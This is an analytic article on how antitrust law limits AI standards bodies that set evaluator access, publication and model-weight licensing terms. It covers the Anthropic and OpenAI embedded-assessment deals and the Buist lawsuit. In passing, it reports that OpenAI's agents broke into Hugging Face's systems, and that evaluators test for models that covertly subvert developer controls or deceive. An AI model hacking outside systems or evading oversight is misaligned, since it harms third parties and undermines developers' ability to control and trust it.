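# Antitrust limits on standards bodies that set access and licensing terms for AI evaluation and model weights

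## What AI standards bodies ask for, and the two laws that apply

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, restricts agreements among firms. The main provisions on agreements are section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both cover more than secret cartels. A standards body is any organisation, whoever runs it, that writes common technical, procedural or contractual rules for an industry. It brings competitors together to settle how they will do business, and courts in both systems have treated the resulting rules as agreements among the members. A good public purpose does not by itself exempt an agreement from either law.

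Standards bodies of this kind are now forming in the AI industry. Developers of the most capable models let outside evaluators test those models for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model works against its developer's intentions. Each developer has mostly negotiated the conditions separately with each evaluator, and evaluators often find them too restrictive. Anyone who designs or judges a standards body in this field therefore soon faces the question of whether several organisations may lawfully agree on the terms they will press AI developers to accept. Developers may also want to agree among themselves on the terms they will offer. In both legal systems, whether such agreements are lawful depends mostly on which terms they cover and what happens to anyone who refuses those terms.

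### What the parties bargain over

In AI evaluation, the parties bargain over access terms, the conditions on which an outside evaluator may test a model. These include depth of access, time, information, confidentiality, publication rights and payment. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by depth, information and time. It does so because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code tied to the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

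An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads answers, much as a customer of a public interface can, but before release. Developers may add a helpful-only version (one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), or a way to switch off the filters on prompts and outputs. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model and two such extras, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through a programming interface, which the taxonomy still classes as black-box access (METR, 2026).

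Grey-box access lets the evaluator see log-probabilities (based on the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text) and some activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), and fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access adds the full activations, the gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would alter its output), and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies.

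Evaluators want deep access because there are too many possible inputs to test with prompts alone, and because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show in response to prompts. Developers worry about leaks, because an outsider with log-probabilities can work out a model's size and some of its architecture, and white-box access might in the worst case let someone reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably contain these risks, for instance an interface that provides deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

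An evaluator may receive minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about each of the training data, the deployment set-up, the developer's internal test results and its safety measures. For internal results, the minimum is a bare assertion, as when OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive information means the full internal reports, with transcripts of attempts to break the model. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Longer periods tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change in the meantime.

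The taxonomy then bundles depth and information into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the Code of Practice | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a model of low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

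The match between levels and phrases is the researchers' own reading of the code, and they add that the standards may change. A standards body that wrote "AL2 for every major release" into its rules would therefore be choosing that term itself, and it could not answer a competition complaint by saying that the code had already imposed it.

Publication rights have no scale in the taxonomy, and the parties have fought hard over them. According to a Reuters account published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October 2026. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on. The account relies on unnamed people close to the talks, and both companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of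 its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. However, Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens by disclosing that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

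In those talks, the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A single developer that insists on this is protecting its trade secrets. If all the large developers adopted the rule together, it could also limit competition, because each evaluator would have only one big customer at a time and little chance to use one developer's offer to negotiate with another.

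Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need different terms because anyone who holds them can run and modify the model. A developer first decides whether to release the weights, and to whom. Publication is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. The developer then sets the permitted uses. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, for example, came with an acceptable-use policy and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The developer also sets the licence price, which has usually been zero for openly published weights.

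The same terms come up for safety tooling, meaning the software, test sets and methods people use to evaluate, monitor or safeguard models. Some of this tooling is free, such as Inspect, the testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute releases under an open-source licence. But a test set loses much of its value once developers can train on its questions, so its owner has a genuine reason to restrict access.

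### Two developers, two sets of terms

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 show how much these terms vary when each developer bargains alone. Both companies had been under pressure since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access".

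Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes it as part of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

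Even METR does not have full access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

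OpenAI published its own terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for models that covertly subvert their developers' controls, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave the most detailed account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

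Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a looser role. OpenAI called its own researchers the "primary audience" for that work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Commentary and news reports described further conditions. The blogger thezvi quoted Apollo's disclosure rules at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved. It also quoted a safety researcher saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. The harshest criticism came from Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing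 OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the article's tone, but the conditions it lists largely match what the assessors published.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, safety case documents |
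| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, with a process for adding others | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
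| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may report the effect |
| Described by | NDTV, Clubic | Apollo Research, thezvi, Boise State Public Radio, Mother Jones | Transluce, Mother Jones |

METR offers the clearest comparison because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it sees roughly what an employee would see. At OpenAI, its first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run to date. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, has not yet been agreed.

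Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it hopes to help establish best practices. A competition lawyer would note that separate bargaining normally produces different terms. thezvi reads Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, which suggests that the developers are competing over terms. A common standard could raise the worst terms to a decent minimum. It could also give every developer a respectable reason to offer no more than that minimum, which would remove the pressure that Anthropic's offer put on OpenAI. Much of the legal analysis involves distinguishing between these two outcomes.

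It also matters whether one company or several adopt the terms. In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI issued the document alone, so it is one company's negotiating position. If three developers agreed to accept assessors only on those seven principles, their agreement would be horizontal, meaning that it is among firms that compete, or could compete, with one another.

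### The bodies that write common terms

Four kinds of body could set such terms. The oldest are the formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, in Europe, CEN and CENELEC. They work through committees, drafts, comments and votes, and they were writing standards for other industries long before AI.

Developers also run their own bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety practices. The members of such a body know the subject well, but they are all on the same side in every negotiation over access.

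Evaluators have their own groups. One of them, the AI Evaluator Forum, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires, among other things, "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever characteristics the evaluator is examining, which is about as vague as the Code of Practice's "appropriate". Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. This is a mild use of a standard, because nobody has to refuse an engagement and readers can see which conditions the developer met.

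Government institutes are the fourth kind. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. (The two have since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute.)

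Common terms can also develop without a standards body. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single process with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. If each company settles its own conditions with METR, there are four separate contracts, but if the companies first discuss with each other what to concede, there is also an agreement among competitors.

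The most ambitious plan comes from developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the joint effort on 15 September 2026. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026.

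*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Unlike the planned authority, FINRA is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can also fine or expel its members, while the new body's enforcement powers are still unsettled. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

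Certification is probably the most delicate of the three tasks for competition, because developers would decide which evaluators qualify, and evaluators sell or donate their services to developers. The authority could also affect companies outside it. Meta is not among the founders, and neither are the many companies that publish their weights. If the authority's rules came to bind them too, or if customers and insurers began to insist on its certificate, three developers would in effect be setting costs for rivals that had no vote. A pre-release testing rule that suits a company selling access through its own interface could be much harder to meet for one that publishes weights and cannot take them back.

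### The US test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long read it to prohibit only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would cover most commercial contracts. Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate economic actors. A developer that decides alone to give evaluators three days of access and no right to publish therefore falls outside it, whatever its reasons.

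Courts then judge agreements in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets among competitors, without examining their effects. The rule also covers some group boycotts, in which firms agree not to deal with someone, or to deal only on set terms. Once a claimant has proved such an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it by showing that the price was fair or the cause was good.

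Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's actual harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the usual sequence in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The claimant must first show a substantial harm to competition in the relevant market. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the claimant can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and claimants lose most of them, so whether a court applies the rule of reason greatly affects a claimant's chances.

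### The EU test

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings (the EU term for anyone who carries on an economic activity, including nonprofits) if the agreements may affect trade between member states and restrict competition by object or by effect. The same rule applies to decisions by an association of undertakings, meaning a body through which firms coordinate, so a vote in a standards body can fall under it even if the members have signed no contract.

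A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that no one has to prove its effects. Price fixing is the standard example. Authorities and courts identify these agreements by looking at their content, aims, and economic and legal context. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if someone shows that it appreciably harms competition compared with what would have happened without it.

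Benefits come in afterwards, under the third paragraph. The Article 101(3) exemption saves a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions, all of them together:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement leaves room for real competition in the market.

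The authority or claimant must prove the restriction, and the firms must prove that the exemption applies. Firms can claim the exemption even for a restriction by object, though they rarely succeed. The American per se rule has no equivalent exemption.

### One agreement under both tests

Suppose three firms that test AI models for dangerous capabilities together carry out 60 per cent of all paid pre-release evaluations. Many of their engagements have lasted five days. The firms now agree not to accept any engagement shorter than 20 business days, though each still sets its own fees.

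In the United States, the parties would first dispute whether the agreement is illegal per se or should be judged under the rule of reason. The firms have not fixed a price, but a developer could still describe the agreement as a boycott of customers who need work done quickly, or as a joint cut in supply, because the firms now refuse work they used to take. A court would probably apply the rule of reason unless the evidence showed that the firms set the minimum to raise fees.

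That suspicion has some basis, because at a daily rate of $10,000, the 20-day minimum raises the price of the smallest job any of the three firms offers from $50,000 to $200,000. If small developers stop buying tests as a result, the claimant has evidence of harm. The firms would reply that rushed evaluations miss things, and they could cite the finding by Charnock and colleagues that short engagements mostly catch the obvious vulnerabilities. That argument helps them to the extent that customers get a better and more comparable product. But the firms could have recommended 20 days and labeled every shorter report as limited in scope. If a label would have worked about as well, their joint refusal to do shorter jobs is hard to defend.

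Under EU law the three firms are undertakings, and they serve developers in several member states. Article 101 lists limiting supply as an example of a restriction, so an authority might try to treat the agreement as a restriction by object. The context weakens that argument because the minimum has a plausible technical reason, the agreement leaves fees open, and the 20 days match the figure in the Code of Practice. The authority would more likely have to prove effects, by examining how many developers would otherwise have bought a five-day test and whether the firms with the remaining 40 per cent of the market could supply them.

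If it did prove them, the firms would turn to the exemption. Better evaluations could plausibly count as technical progress. Consumers would get a fair share if the gain in reliability outweighed the higher price. Evaluators outside the agreement can still sell short tests, which helps with the last condition. Indispensability would be the hardest condition to meet because, as in the United States, a label might have been enough.

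Suppose the three firms add a clause setting a common daily rate of $10,000. An American court would very likely apply the per se rule to that clause and refuse to consider arguments about false negatives. In the EU, the clause would be a restriction by object, though an exemption would be possible in theory. Article 101(2) makes a prohibited clause void, and the 20-day minimum would then survive only if a court could separate it from the price.

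## Establishing who is agreeing, and in which market

A competition claim against a standards body can fail before anyone examines the terms the body set. The claimant first has to show that separate economic actors made an agreement and that competition law covers those actors. Unless courts condemn that kind of agreement outright, the claimant usually also has to identify the market the agreement harmed.

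### Parallel conduct, public endorsement and commitment

The three evaluators in the earlier example refuse any engagement shorter than 20 business days. Each might have read the Code of Practice and independently adopted its figure, which is lawful. All three might have signed a document, which is plainly an agreement. Or one might have published an essay urging the whole field to turn down short jobs, and the other two might have praised it in public. Lawyers would argue about whether that was an agreement.

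The leading American case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional companies left over from the break-up of AT&T had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They inferred the agreement mainly from the companies' failure to enter neighbouring territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because claimants must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that fits equally well with each firm's own interests is not enough. The subscribers had also quoted one chief executive, who told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Court found this remark insufficient too.

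Claimants therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make independent action a less likely explanation. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let a case proceed against twelve makers of containerboard, the material for cardboard boxes. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), the buyers alleged at least seven rounds of price increases, totalling about 30 per cent. The judge found that six of the rounds suggested an agreement, because the companies announced and made their increases so close together under very different economic conditions. In the first round, after two and a half years without an increase, they allegedly all raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day. The public announcements counted against the companies because matching action followed.

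Two days before that ruling, a New York judge had dismissed claims against makers of concrete additives. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) explains that the buyers had alleged contacts among French executives through a French trade organisation, but not contacts among the American affiliates or parallel price rises in the United States. For a transatlantic standards body, this means that a conversation in a Paris committee is poor evidence of an agreement about terms in California.

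The same conversation could be enough in Europe. Article 101 covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly substitutes practical cooperation for the risks of competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting may be enough. Courts presume that firms which exchange sensitive information and stay in the market take that information into account. So if one evaluator privately tells the other two that it will refuse short jobs from January, and they say nothing and keep trading, they will have to rebut that presumption. The safest way to do so is to object openly or report the contact to an authority.

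Parallel conduct alone is weak evidence in Europe too. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that it proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation for the conduct. Public announcements are harder to classify. They help customers plan if they are binding, but tentative ones mostly help rivals decide whether to follow. The European Commission investigated 14 container shipping lines that regularly published intended price increases, and in 2016 it accepted their promise that any figures they published would bind them as maximum prices.

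AI developers have made both sorts of statement. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that this step requires no coordination among competitors. Some months earlier, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) examines that passage at length. Such a conditional promise depends on rivals responding, so it looks much more like an offer.

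Felstead compares several ways of organising a pause, and the comparison carries over to access terms. The legal risk is lowest if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and highest under a formal pact. In an intermediate design, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor whose findings trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is more defensible than a pact, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. He adds that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

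Courts can infer that competitors agreed with one another even when each contracted separately with a common partner. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight as addressees, so each knew that the others had received the same request, and the distributors soon did most of what it asked. The Supreme Court held that this evidence supported an inference that the distributors had agreed with one another. An evaluator that sends one set of proposed terms to four developers, and tells each that the other three are considering it, creates similar evidence.

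### The subscribers' case against four developers

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that they allege a horizontal agreement among the four companies to slow improvements to their competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times the proven loss). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, is about the pace of development, not directly about access terms, but the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the same few days as the promises on embedded evaluators.

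The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They allege that the companies made the agreement entirely in public. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the approving replies that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day as the acceptance. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

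The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement is weak evidence because it asked governments for help, and American law generally protects joint petitions to government. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

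The plaintiffs also treat an exchange between Amodei and Altman as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs' inference seems weak, because a firm may ask for permission in order to stay within the law. Altman's sentence in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* is also about beginning "the work of providing this confidence" in safety, and does not mention slowing anything down.

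A public agreement can still break the law. In August 2026 a Massachusetts judge let students proceed against 32 private colleges over Early Decision, under which applicants commit to one college in advance. The judge treated a joint statement in which colleges agreed to honour one another's Early Decision commitments as direct evidence of an agreement, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*. Colleges that had not joined the statement also stayed in the case, because the students alleged that they had acted in line with it, for instance by sharing lists of admitted applicants. A published access standard signed by developers would likewise be direct evidence of an agreement.

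The chief executives' posts are much vaguer than that. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces, Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but gave no date, limit or model. His one specific commitment, on evaluators' access, is ambiguous evidence of an agreement, because a firm that matches a rival's better offer is competing. It would look more like an agreement if OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's terms and go no further.

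The plaintiffs filed six days after the essay, too soon to show much of the matching conduct that the containerboard buyers could point to. Any slowdown at OpenAI may also have had a cause unrelated to its rivals. Holland & Knight recount that OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider development after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies' own statements have weakened their antitrust position. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he told the press antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output. The companies could have stressed shared safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. Careful wording would not protect a pact to slow down, but a body that is writing protocols should make sure its minutes show that.

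Harm may be harder to prove than agreement. The plaintiffs say that their subscriptions are worth less if the products improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They buy directly from the defendants, which helps because federal law bars most indirect purchasers from damages. But to win damages, they must show a loss that has already happened, which means estimating what Claude or ChatGPT could have done by a given date without the agreement and what the difference was worth to someone paying a fixed monthly price. An injunction requires only a threatened loss. An evaluator that lost a contract because developers had jointly agreed to refuse its terms would have a far more concrete injury.

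SpaceXAI wanted to split off from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the other defendants. That ruling leaves open whether the plaintiffs have described a plausible agreement.

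### When the members act through one body

Incorporating a standards body does not necessarily take its decisions outside section 1. American law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one actor, which cannot conspire with itself, but the Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to a jointly run body in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010).

The NFL's 32 teams each owned their names and logos and licensed them through a common company, NFL Properties. In 2000 the teams voted to let it grant exclusive licences. NFL Properties gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive licence for headwear, and American Needle, which had made team hats for years, lost its licence. The league argued that NFL Properties was a single firm making its own decision. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement brought together separate economic actors that would otherwise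 have made independent decisions. The teams could have competed to license their logos, so their joint decision fell under section 1. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide, under the rule of reason, whether the exclusive licence was illegal.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be in a similar position. Its founders would go on selling rival models and hiring evaluators separately, so a vote they controlled on access terms would be a decision among competitors. If the board had no ties to developers and they could not overrule it, the evidence of a horizontal agreement would be weaker, but the developers' promises to each other to obey the board could still count as an agreement.

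Members are not automatically liable for everything a body does. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, held in *Kendall v. Visa* (2008) that belonging to an association or sitting on its board is not enough to make a member liable. The claimant must show that the member took part in the restraint. But in *Osborn v. Visa* (2015), another appeals court allowed a case over cash-machine fees to proceed, in which banks had allegedly used a card network to adopt and enforce the disputed rules. Members can also be liable when the body is not. In the Early Decision case, the judge dismissed the trade organisation for lack of allegations that it had joined the conspiracy, but kept the colleges in the case.

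European law applies to the body more directly, through its rule on decisions by associations of undertakings, which covers even non-binding decisions. In *Verband der Sachversicherer* (1987), the Court of Justice applied the rule to a German insurers' association that had only recommended premium increases, because the recommendation expressed a real intention to coordinate the members. Calling a five-day limit on testing a recommendation would therefore do little to keep a standards body outside the rule.

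Restructuring a standards body as an independent company may not stop it from being treated as an association of its members. MasterCard became a listed company in 2006 and argued that its member banks no longer controlled it. The Court of Justice still treated it as an association of undertakings in 2014, because the banks kept decision-making powers over important parts of the business and shared its interest in the disputed fees. When an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, the Commission can calculate the maximum fine from the turnover of the members active on the affected market. That maximum could be very large for a body whose members include Google.

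### Nonprofits and public institutes

Many evaluators are nonprofits, but section 1 has no general exception for them. American courts instead ask whether the activity is commercial. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court applied the Sherman Act to an agreement on financial aid among the Ivy League universities and MIT, because the aid determined what students paid. The court also ordered a fuller inquiry into the agreement's benefits.

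It is less certain that antitrust law covers donated work, such as Transluce's assessment at OpenAI. If several charities agreed on conditions only for free work, they could argue that they were not engaged in commerce. That argument would be weaker if they also sold evaluations or if paid evaluators joined the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has limited power over nonprofits, but it can act against an association that brings substantial economic benefits to for-profit members. That limit does not apply to Sherman Act cases brought by the Justice Department or private claimants.

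The Supreme Court held in *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to the antitrust laws. The same reasoning should protect the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it would not cover developers who make a private deal at one of the Center's meetings.

In the EU, whether a standards body is an undertaking, and so subject to competition law, depends on the activity in question, whatever the body's legal form. The main authority on standards is *SELEX*. SELEX, an Italian supplier of air traffic systems, complained that Eurocontrol, the international organisation that coordinates air navigation in Europe, had abused a dominant position, partly through the way it set technical standards and handled rights in prototypes. The Commission rejected the complaint, the General Court upheld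 that decision in 2006, and the Court of Justice dismissed SELEX's appeal in 2009. The Court of Justice held that Eurocontrol set standards as part of a public task that states had given it, so the activity was not economic and Eurocontrol was not acting as an undertaking. It reached the same conclusion about Eurocontrol's advice to national administrations on buying equipment, which the General Court had classed as economic.

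A public institute that publishes testing standards under a legal mandate could rely on *SELEX*. A private body set up by three developers has no comparable public task, and its founders are undertakings in any case. Even a public institute would have a weaker argument if it began selling evaluations in competition with private firms. In *MOTOE* (2008), the Court of Justice treated a nonprofit Greek motoring club as an undertaking because it organised and marketed motorcycle races. The club also had a say in whether rival organisers could hold races. An evaluator with the power to certify other evaluators would combine the same two roles.

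### Evaluators and the labour exemptions

Workers may bargain together over pay and conditions without breaking competition law, and evaluators facing a few very rich developers might feel entitled to do the same. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 exempt unions acting in their own interest. Courts have also exempted agreements that emerge from collective bargaining with employers.

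The labour exemption does not always require formal employment. In 2022 the First Circuit applied it to Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race for the fees on offer, although they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. The Supreme Court had denied the exemption to fishermen in *Columbia River Packers v. Hinton* (1942) because they were selling fish, and the Court saw a dispute between businesses over the terms of sale.

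METR and Apollo Research are closer to the fishermen. They employ staff, own testing methods, choose which developers to work with, and supply a finished assessment. The six METR people working inside Anthropic could bargain collectively with METR over their salaries, but METR and Apollo could not use the labour exemption to bargain jointly with Anthropic over access. Other justifications might be open to them.

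The Court of Justice drew a similar line in *FNV Kunsten* (2014), which concerned a Dutch collective agreement setting minimum fees for substitute orchestra musicians, including self-employed ones. The Court held that genuinely self-employed people are undertakings, so a union negotiating for them acts as an association of undertakings. The agreement would escape Article 101 only if the substitutes were "false self-employed", meaning their situation was comparable to that of employees. National courts look at whether such people can decide their own market conduct and whether they share the commercial risk.

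The European Commission went further in its 2022 guidelines for solo self-employed people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. It considers their collective agreements on working conditions to fall outside Article 101 if the workers earn at least half their annual work income from one customer, work side by side with employees, or work through a digital labour platform. It also says it will not intervene when other solo workers bargain with a customer that has at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million, a threshold that every large AI developer passes.

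Freelance red-teamers, individuals whom developers pay to attack a model and report its failures, could therefore negotiate hourly pay together in the EU. The guidelines would help them less with publication rights or access to activations, which are hard to describe as working conditions. An evaluator organisation with staff and its own testing software falls outside the guidelines.

### Choosing the market

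American courts do not need a market definition to condemn price fixing, and European authorities need only a limited one for a restriction by object. In most other cases, the choice of market strongly affects the result. The usual test is whether a hypothetical sole supplier of a service could profitably raise its price by around 5 per cent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is wider. Evaluations are sometimes free, so a better test may be whether that supplier could worsen its terms, for example by taking longer or publishing less.

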